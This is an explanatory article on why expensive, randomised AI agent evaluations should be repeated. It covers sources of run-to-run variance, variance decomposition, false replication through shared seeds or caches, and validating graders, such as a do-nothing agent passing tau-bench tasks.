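# Validating costly, random AI evaluations by repeating them

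## Why one run of an expensive evaluation is not enough

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of problems and scores its performance. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a model, customers use them to choose a product, and public bodies use them to judge what a system can do. For frontier models, the strongest of their time, a single evaluation can take days and cost thousands of dollars. The same system will also usually get two different scores when tested twice in the same way. Anyone relying on a score needs to know how much of it is due to chance, and the direct way to find out is to run the evaluation again. Most evaluators don't do this because each repeat costs as much as the first run.

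### The parts of an evaluation

Most of the expensive evaluations test AI agents. An agent combines a large language model with a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model act. The model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. When it writes a request to run a command or open a file, the harness carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

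A task is one problem with a stated condition for success, and an attempt is one try at it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from its outcome. An agent that books flights may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked one, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader, which may be code, a second language model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. A run is one attempt at every task, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

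SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation of programming agents, has 500 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a real bug report from a public software project, and the grader runs the project's automated tests on the agent's fix.

### Where chance enters

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists four origins of variation: the sampling of text, the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure itself.

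Sampling is deliberate. For each position in the text the model computes a number $z_i$ for every candidate token $i$, and the serving software converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the setting $T$, called the temperature, concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software by convention skips the draw and takes the token with the highest number.

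Even at temperature 0 and in the same surroundings, attempts at the same task can differ, because computers round their numbers and the result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (Suiche) gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. A provider processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, whom Willison (2025) quotes, regard this as the main cause, because the batch size varies with the unpredictable load on the server. In their test, as Suiche relates it, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts, which were the same for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. A rounding error changes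 the text only where two candidate tokens are almost tied, but a long attempt contains many such places.

The test environment also adds variation. Programming agents usually work inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with a fixed allowance of memory. If a container is shut down as soon as it exceeds the allowance, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six memory and processor regimes, using the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. From the strictest regime to no cap, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent to 0.5 percent and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Much of that rise is not due to chance, since generous limits also let the agent try methods that need more resources, so evaluators should state the limit as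 a condition of the test. But chance partly determines which containers hit the limit. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers answer more slowly when they are busy, though they did not measure this effect.

Language-model graders can also vary. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, lists borderline judgements of correctness as one source of its remaining variation. Across six runs of GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions at temperature 0, the best and worst scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions.

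A trivial difference between two attempts can change an agent's result, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. Once the attempts differ by a word, the probabilities of later tokens differ too, then the commands, and then the files that the commands return. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one such case at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts by the same agent matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the agent assumed a file path, searched only that file and later inserted its code at a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

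### How far identical runs differ

The Django case comes from the largest published measurement of this variation in agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with each of two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They used both the temperature recommended by the developers and temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the mean score of the ten runs in percent, followed by their standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from that mean.

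| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 points in the least steady. Many papers report improvements smaller than that from one run of each agent. If scores are roughly normally distributed with the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about one time in three, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. So if one agent scores 31 percent and another 33 percent in one run each, a reader learns little about which is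 better. According to the study, reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent.

Temperature 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings, and in some the standard deviation rose. The rises may be due to chance, since ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's mean score on nano-agent from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a weaker system than the one people use, and still not get repeatable scores.

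The gap between the two columns for Devstral-2 is larger than any of these effects. The model solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in one harness and 34.9 percent in the other. Repeating the evaluation in only one harness, however many times, would not reveal this difference, so a score measures the model and the harness together.

The mean over runs estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Ten attempts at each task also allow estimates of two other quantities. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Take $N$ tasks, with $m$ attempts at each and $c_i$ successes on task $i$. The authors' formulas rest on two shares for each task,

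$$F_i = \binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad S_i = \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

and on their averages over all the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{F_1+\dots+F_N}{N}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{S_1+\dots+S_N}{N}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ counts the ways of picking $k$ attempts out of $m$. $F_i$ is the share of those picks that contain only failures, and $S_i$ is the share that contain only successes. Suppose $k$ is 5 and an agent solved a task in 7 of 10 attempts. Only three attempts failed, so any five must include a success. $F_i$ is therefore 0, and the task counts in full towards pass@5. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, 21 contain only successes, so $S_i$ is 0.083 and the task adds little to pass^5. At $k=1$ both formulas reduce to the plain success rate.

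For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, pass@1 was 34.4 percent, pass@5 was 52.9 percent and pass^5 was 15.5 percent. In five attempts, the agent would therefore fail every time on about 47 percent of the tasks, succeed every time on 15.5 percent, and have mixed results on the remaining 37 percent or so. Results can differ from one run to the next only on that last group. If the agent had had a 34.4 percent chance of success on every task, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 less than 1 percent. The real figures are much closer together because the agent was almost certain to fail on many tasks and almost certain to succeed on others.

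Which of the three numbers matters depends on the use. Pass@k is suitable when someone can check the results and keep one that works, and pass^k is suitable for a service that customers expect to work every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent chance of succeeding at a task has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Attempts diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, half of the pairs of attempts had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1.0, and by the 56th at temperature 0. Early divergence does not always change the outcome. In the example above, the agent got the same result every time on more than 60 percent of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to show more variation because small differences have more time to grow. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a longer attempt also gives an agent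 more chances to notice a mistake.

All three models have open weights, which anyone can download and run, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. The best systems had passed 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the time Anthropic wrote its guide. An agent that solves nearly everything has less room to vary on that set of tasks, so the table can't be used to predict the spread of a frontier model's results. Many commercial harnesses also shorten or summarise long transcripts, which the harnesses in the study did not do. The mechanism still applies to other models and harnesses, and nobody can assume the spread is small before measuring it.

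On some tests, scores vary little between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Each question on that benchmark is worth one point, compared with a fifth of a point for each task in SWE-bench Verified.

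### What repetition costs

Ten runs of a short quiz cost little. Evaluating agents costs more because every step of every attempt needs at least one call to the model. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes a shared format for evaluation results, collected the published costs in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on running nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. One evaluation of one agent on PaperBench, where the agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, and eight would cost more than $75,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's organisers have temporarily stopped adding new models so that they can work on reliability.

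Those figures date from April 2026 and rest partly on older models. Later figures are mixed. One run of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of 300 tasks on websites, cost from $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol to about $800 with Claude Opus 4.7, so many research groups can afford ten runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars and one pass of its multimodal counterpart at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Settings affect cost as much as the choice of test does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, paid about $4,800 to run Claude Opus 4.7 through its main index at maximum effort, and about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which earned the same score.

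One mathematics benchmark is at the upper end of the cost range. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allow one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of spending and 72 hours of working time. The run with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, and the other 66 attempts used up their budget.

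Epoch AI, a research institute, then made further attempts with the same model, bringing the total bill to more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved three more problems only some of the time, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. The budgets were larger and the setup varied, so these were not strict replications. Every solution to the three extra problems also cost more than $300, so it would have fallen outside the official rules. The attempts still show that a frontier model can fail at a problem and solve it on another try, but finding this out cost eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

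Techniques for shrinking a benchmark can cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of a hundred or more, but they cut the cost of agent evaluations by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. According to the EvalEval account, university groups, public AI safety institutes and journalists are therefore limited more by money than by methods. This leaves the firms that build the models best able to measure them well.

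### The likeness to random simulation models

Other fields have long worked with programs whose results differ from run to run. A traffic model randomly picks when cars join a road. An epidemic model randomly picks which contacts pass on an infection, and if the first patient happens to infect nobody, that run has no epidemic. Climate modellers start the same model from slightly different states of the atmosphere, because small differences grow. Many such models have parts that closely match those of an agent evaluation. *Agent-Based Modelling* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) describes models made up of agents, an environment and rules, in which each agent repeatedly perceives its situation, decides and acts. In an AI evaluation, the language model takes the place of the decision rule, and the harness and its tools supply the environment.

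Modellers face the same complaint, that one run of a random model supports no reliable conclusion. Shoukat and Moghadas mention a partial answer: each run proves that the rules used, applied to that starting point, can lead to that result. The same is true of AI evaluations. One checked proof of an Erdős problem establishes that the system can produce it, but only further attempts can show how often it would.

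Modellers also distinguish three kinds of checking. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. In an epidemic model, patients should recover after the stated number of days, and in an evaluation, the grader should accept a correct solution and reject an empty one. Calibration means adjusting the program until its results match cases whose answer is known. An epidemiologist tunes the infection rate until the model reproduces a past outbreak, and an evaluator adjusts a grading model until its grades match those experts have already given. Validation means checking that the result is accurate enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw. A model good enough to show that closing schools slows an epidemic may be far too rough to predict the number of hospital beds needed, and an evaluation that separates a weak agent from a strong one may be useless for ranking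 two strong ones.

Unlike a modeller running a simulation, an evaluator usually cannot control the randomness of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. A simulation generates its random numbers from a single starting number, the seed, and the same seed on the same machine normally reproduces the same run. The modeller can therefore replay a strange result to find its cause, or expose two policies to the same sequence of chance events. With hosted models, even the older settings are disappearing. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores temperature and two related sampling settings, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, also reports that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

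Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can recover much of this control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request and keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size, but runs about 34 percent slower on average. The seed controls only the model's text, so a slow tool or a container that runs out of memory can still change the course of an attempt. With a hosted model, the evaluator can run new attempts while the budget lasts but cannot reproduce the randomness of an earlier one, so the saved transcript is the only way to study an odd result.

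## Deciding what is measured and what counts as an independent run

An evaluator who repeats a run must decide what to keep the same and what to change. The choice depends on the claim that the score has to support. Suppose an agent solves half of 500 programming tasks. Its evaluator might want to make any of these claims:

- This model, in this harness, solves about half of these 500 tasks.
- This model, in this harness, solves about half of all tasks of this kind.
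- This model solves about half of such tasks in any reasonable harness.
- This training recipe produces models that solve about half of such tasks.

New attempts at the same tasks are enough to support a claim about these 500 tasks. A claim about all tasks of this kind must also account for chance in which tasks the designers picked. A claim about any reasonable harness requires testing several, because the harness can change scores a lot, as it did for Devstral-2. A claim about a training recipe requires training several models from scratch with that recipe, because training is also random.

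The US standards institute NIST has named the two narrower targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Evaluators often conflate different measures of performance, and then nobody can tell which uncertainty applies to the score.

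Sometimes only the fixed set of questions matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public, so a learner only has to master the list. The same holds for problems that people want solved for their own sake, such as the Erdős problems. Most benchmarks, however, are used as samples of a wider ability.

### Variance between tasks and within tasks

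Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt at task $i$ succeeds, and let $\mu$ be the mean of these chances over all tasks of the kind in question. An attempt scores 1 or 0. The variance of a score is its mean squared distance from its own mean. For one attempt at a randomly chosen task, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[(p_i-\mu)^2\big]}_{B,\ \text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{W,\ \text{within tasks}}$$

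$\mathrm{E}$ is the average over tasks. $B$ is large when the agent finds some tasks easy and others hard, and $W$ is large when attempts at the same task often end differently. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the sum, because it gives $B=\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]-\mu^2$ and $W=\mu-\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]$, and $\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]$ cancels when the two are added. Wang calls $B$ the data variance and $W$ the prediction variance.

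Now suppose the agent makes $K$ independent attempts at each of $N$ tasks. Averaging the $K$ attempts at a task divides the within-task part by $K$ and leaves the between-task part alone, because all the attempts face the same task. Averaging over $N$ independently drawn tasks then divides everything by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{B + W/K}{N}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For a claim about the fixed set of tasks, $B$ drops out and the variance is $W/(KN)$.

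A hypothetical agent tested on 500 tasks always solves 150 of them, never solves another 150 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. Its mean score is 0.5, its between-task variance is 0.15 and its within-task variance is 0.10. The number of tasks it solves varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}$, or 7.1 tasks, which is 1.41 percentage points. That is close to the median of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

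| Runs | For these 500 tasks | For tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.73 |

Ten runs cut the standard error by two thirds for performance on these 500 tasks, but by only a fifth for performance on tasks of this kind in general. In the second case, no number of runs can bring it below 1.73 points, the square root of 0.15/500.

An evaluator who looks only at the spread between runs will miss that floor. Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, the repeats show no spread. But if A has an even chance of knowing the answer to any new question, its score on another 100 questions would typically differ from 50 by about 5, so a lead of 2 is poor evidence that B is better. Developers have the same problem when they plot a model's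 score during training, because every point on the curve comes from the same questions.

Lowering the temperature can make scores steadier from run to run without reducing the total uncertainty. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the variance within tasks but increased the variance between tasks, and the total stayed about the same.

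To estimate the two parts from real attempts, let $r_i$ be the share of the $K$ attempts at task $i$ that succeeded, and $\bar r$ the mean of these shares:

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{K}{K-1}\,r_i(1-r_i), \qquad \hat B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)^2 - \frac{\hat W}{K}$$

The subtraction matters because the observed shares $r_i$ are partly luck. With five attempts per task, the shares in the running example would have a variance of about 0.17, of which 0.02 comes from $W/K$. Adding tasks does not remove this error. Wang estimated the between-task variance of differences between models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question. Leaving out the correction caused an error of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

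The formula for $\hat W$ fails when $K$ is 1. A single run of pass-or-fail tasks is still enough to calculate the total variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the 2.24 points in the table, but not to estimate how much the score would change on a repeat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that language models grade, uses three runs for this reason. Its model of a score also includes a term for how a particular grader treats a particular system. If a grader favours one system's style on every task, adding more tasks or attempts will not average that out.

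The standard error for tasks of this kind also assumes that the designers drew their tasks independently from some population. In practice, they usually use whatever tasks they can find, and several may come from the same software project. Knopov and Shvai (2026) add in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a benchmark may draw its tasks from a source that differs from the field it is supposed to represent. More tasks from that source cannot reveal the mismatch, so the evaluator needs other benchmarks.

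### When training also varies

A claim about a training recipe adds a third level to the formula. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured all three levels in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent sees part of a seven-by-seven grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of neural network, one with memory and one without, from 30 seeds each. The training seed determined a network's starting weights, the order of its training maps and its random actions during training. Each trained network played the same 64 test maps once, and then three more times with new random actions. Training 60 networks was practical because they were small enough to train on a laptop.

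Here a map takes the place of a task. With $n_s$ trained networks, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ attempts by each network at each map, the variance of the mean score is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

The third term is included because two networks from the same recipe may do poorly on different maps. For the network without memory, Reveron-Fonseca estimated the four variances, in the order of the formula, at 0.0032, 0.0911, 0.0184 and 0.1313.

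The training seed has by far the smallest variance of the four. But if someone trains one network and has it play 64 maps once each, the four terms become 0.0032, 0.0014, 0.0003 and 0.0021, and the training term is the largest. The other three shrink as the network plays more maps, but only training more networks reduces the training term, so the standard error for the recipe stays above 5.7 points however long an evaluator tests a single network.

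Adding more networks does not make up for having too few maps either. With 64 maps, variation between maps alone leaves a standard error of 3.8 points for a claim about new maps. A 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5 points would take at least 140 maps, even with an unlimited number of networks. The number of seeds needed to compare the two kinds of network also depends on the claim. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the 64 maps in the test, but 178 for maps in general.

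How an evaluator summarises results affects which repeats are useful. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each network had "acquired" the task, meaning it passed a threshold in two consecutive tests during training. Replaying the saved networks with new random actions changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. About three quarters of the variance in the verdict came from the evaluation, so repeated testing helps much more with this measure than with the final success rate.

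Training luck also affects much larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. After several new training sets failed to raise the score, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions, with no random sampling of the answers. This 7.7-point range exceeded every difference between recipes they had been trying to explain.

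Three models give only a rough idea of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimated 4.4 points. The scores look more like two ordinary results and one failure than an even scatter, since the weak model did much worse on logic questions and often omitted the required answer line. Some properties hardly changed with the seed. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek.

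Developers rarely train a frontier model twice, so claims about its training recipe usually rest on a single training run. A developer who credits a higher score to a new training method has to account for variation between training runs, but customers and safety testers can ignore it because they deal with one finished model.

### Repeats that share their randomness

Repeating a run measures only the variation that comes from random choices made anew each time. Treating ten runs as independent when they share some of their random choices is false replication. Their results agree more closely than those of ten independent runs would, so their spread understates the uncertainty.

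One cause is that runs share a saved starting point. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, tested a two-stage system on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, first wrote two programs for each puzzle. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined these programs to find ones that reproduced the examples. Because the researchers had saved the model's programs, they could repeat the search without calling the model again.

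Four repeats from the same saved programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 solved puzzles. When the researchers drew new programs from the model three times, the standard deviation between the draws was 2.24, about twelve times as large. Three draws give only a rough estimate, but chance would rarely produce so wide a gap. The repeats from saved programs correctly measured the randomness in the search, but they left out the randomness in the model's first answers, which mattered far more in this system.

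In another test, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let the search call the model for further help. They ran this version eight times with the same saved programs and search seed. The results still ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 solved puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86, because the provider's model replied differently each time. So fixing every seed the evaluator controlled did not make the system repeatable. The eight runs also did not capture the system's full variation, since they all began from the same programs.

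Starting two methods from the same point is useful for comparing them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave the search and a simpler method the same two programs per puzzle, so that lucky programs would help both. They did this for three separate draws of programs, and the search solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles than the simpler method. They still needed several draws because the size of the advantage depended on the programs.

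A software default can also make repeated runs less independent. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, used to leave its seed unset, so repeats at temperatures above 0 gave different results. The newer V1 engine sets the seed to 0 by default, so an evaluator who restarts the server before each of ten runs may draw the same random numbers ten times. The evaluator might not notice, because the runs may still differ slightly. According to the vLLM documentation, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and software version, and even then some features need special settings. If the evaluator mistakes these small differences for the full variation between runs, the agent can look more consistent than it is.

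Stored responses have a similar effect. To save money, evaluation software can keep each response and return it when the same request comes again. One NVIDIA tool identifies requests by a hash, a short code computed from their content, and skips the call to the model if it finds a match. With an agent, this can replay a whole attempt. The first request is identical, so the agent gets the old response and issues the old command. If the command returns the same output, the second request is identical too. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoids this by keeping a separate store for each repeat within an evaluation, though users can turn off this separation.

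Evaluators can check transcripts for false replication. Independent attempts usually diverge early, so attempts that match for hundreds of tokens at a temperature such as 1.0 probably share a seed or a stored answer.

The variance formula provides a second check. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the run scores in the running example should have a standard deviation of about 1.41 points. A much smaller spread suggests that the runs share randomness. A spread of 3 points would suggest that something, such as an overloaded server, affected many tasks in the same run together. In that case, the number of runs matters more than the number of attempts, and the formula for independent attempts gives too small a standard error.

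Repeating only one stage of training can also produce false replication. Knopov and Shvai examined three language tasks using the MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 copies of BERT, an early language model. Its makers pretrained each copy on general text from a different seed, then fine-tuned it five times for each task, giving 125 models per task. On all three tasks, the fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variance than the pretraining seed. The pretraining seed still accounted for 38 percent on each of two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and for 13 percent on the third.

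A researcher might fine-tune one pretrained copy of a model five times and treat the results as five runs of the whole recipe. On SST-2, if the total variance of a single run is set to 1, fine-tuning contributes 0.62 and pretraining 0.38. The variance of the five-run mean therefore appears to be 0.62/5, or 0.124. But all five models share one pretraining draw, so the true variance is 0.124 + 0.38, or 0.504, and the true standard error is about twice the apparent one. Knopov and Shvai conclude that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. If both methods only fine-tune an existing model, fine-tuning it again is a full replication for that model, but not if the methods also differ in pretraining.

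An evaluator can also include uncertainty that is irrelevant to the claim. All 25 models that Knopov and Shvai compared on SST-2 classified the same 82 percent of the 872 test sentences correctly, so their scores differed little. To show that two training methods perform within one point of each other on those sentences, a researcher needs about five runs of each. Including the variance from the choice of sentences would raise the number to 20, even though the claim is only about those sentences.

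### Matching the conclusion to the repeats

Before the first run, the evaluator can list everything that could turn out differently and every choice that another competent evaluator might make differently. The evaluator then marks each item as fixed, redrawn in every repeat, or impossible to redraw.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation from whatever is sampled anew in each run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this to prompts. An evaluator may average over several wordings if they all test the same thing, with the same content, answer format and scoring. But temperature and scoring method are deliberate choices, so the paper recommends trying several settings, or at least reporting how the score changes with them.

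Tasks are a special case. They stay fixed, but 500 of them show how much tasks differ, so the evaluator can calculate the uncertainty from having picked these ones. A single harness provides no such information about other harnesses. For ten runs of the example evaluation on a hosted model, the list might look like this:

| Source of variation | Status | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model samples | Redrawn | Covered by the spread between runs |
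| Server load | Redrawn, if the runs take place at different hours and days | Otherwise the score applies to the conditions at that time |
| Language-model grader | Redrawn, if it grades every attempt afresh | Biases that all its grades share remain |
| Tasks | Fixed | The standard error is 0.45 points for these tasks and 1.79 for tasks of this kind |
| Prompt, temperature and limits | Fixed | The score applies to these settings |
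| Harness | Fixed | The score applies to this harness |
| Provider's version of the model | Impossible to redraw once the provider replaces it | The report needs the version and the dates |
| Training | Impossible to redraw | The score supports no claim about the recipe |

The evaluator can then report that this version of the model, in this harness and at these settings, solved 50 percent of the 500 tasks, with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. To extend the claim to similar tasks, the evaluator should report a standard error of 1.79 points and explain why the 500 tasks are a fair sample of them.

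## Checking and calibrating the evaluation before the main runs

More runs do not help if an evaluation makes the same mistake in all of them. If a grader's tests reject a correct solution, they will reject it in every run, and the close agreement between runs will make the wrong score look reliable. Simulation modellers look for such mistakes before they make their production runs, the ones they intend to report. Averill Law, who wrote a standard textbook on simulation, gives the usual order of work in his tutorial *Secrets of Successful Simulation Studies* (2025). The modellers write down their assumptions and ask experts to check them. They then write the program, verify it, make a few pilot runs and compare the results with the real system. They plan the production runs only after that.

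Robert Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, advises modellers to decide how accurate a model must be before they start building it, or very soon after. An evaluator who wants to distinguish two agents whose scores differ by about 5 percentage points might decide that grading mistakes may move a score by 1 point at most. Without a limit set in advance, anyone who later finds a 2-point mistake can call it small enough. Sargent also wants the parties to agree in advance on the tests and on who will judge the results, preferably the model's users or an independent third party rather than the team that built it.

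The written assumptions matter because modellers often misunderstand what they are modelling. Law describes an oil company that wanted to know how many tankers it needed to carry crude oil from Alaska. Several experts had missed the first meeting. When the modellers later read their assumptions aloud, point by point, to a fuller audience, many of the assumptions proved wrong or incomplete, including those about how storms affect the port. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to go through each task with someone who does that kind of work and ask what a correct result looks like and which other results would be acceptable.

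### Testing the tasks and the grader

Many of the checks that Sargent describes have a direct counterpart in an agent evaluation:

| Check on a simulation | Check on an evaluation | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run a simple case whose answer is known | Submit a reference solution, which must pass | Missing files, broken containers, a grader that rejects correct work |
| Set an input to an extreme value | Submit nothing, which must fail | Tasks that an idle agent can pass |
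| Follow one item through the whole program | Read complete transcripts | Failed tools, leaked answers, misread submissions |
| Rewrite a critical part and compare the results | Grade the same attempts with a second, independently written grader | Programming errors in the first grader |

Sargent's example of an extreme value in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2005) is a factory with no unfinished goods, which should usually produce no output. Similarly, an agent that does no work should earn no points, but such an agent earned many on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

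In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, looks up records in a database and changes them where company policy allows. As *Counsel* (2026) explains, the grader compares the final database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any information that the task requires. In some tasks, including one where the customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, the goal state is the original database and no information is required. An agent therefore passes these tasks if it ends the conversation at once.

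*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the original airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks. An agent that printed all the data passed slightly more, 40 and 9.6 percent, because the text required in a few tasks was as trivial as the number 4. Repeating the run could not have exposed the fault, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. Its pass@k and pass^k on the airline tasks are both 38 percent for any number of attempts.

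This floor changes the meaning of published scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30 percent and o3 scored 20 percent, both below the do-nothing agent. A working agent can score lower because a mistaken change to the database fails a task that the do-nothing agent would pass. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent, or 27 tasks. If an agent can pass 19 of the 50 tasks by doing nothing, Claude Opus 4.1 may have solved anywhere from 8 to 27 of the other 31, or 26 to 87 percent. Subtracting 38 percentage points from every score would not correct for this, because the total doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. The evaluator has to report the two groups of tasks separately or change the tasks, for instance by requiring the agent to explain its refusal to the customer.

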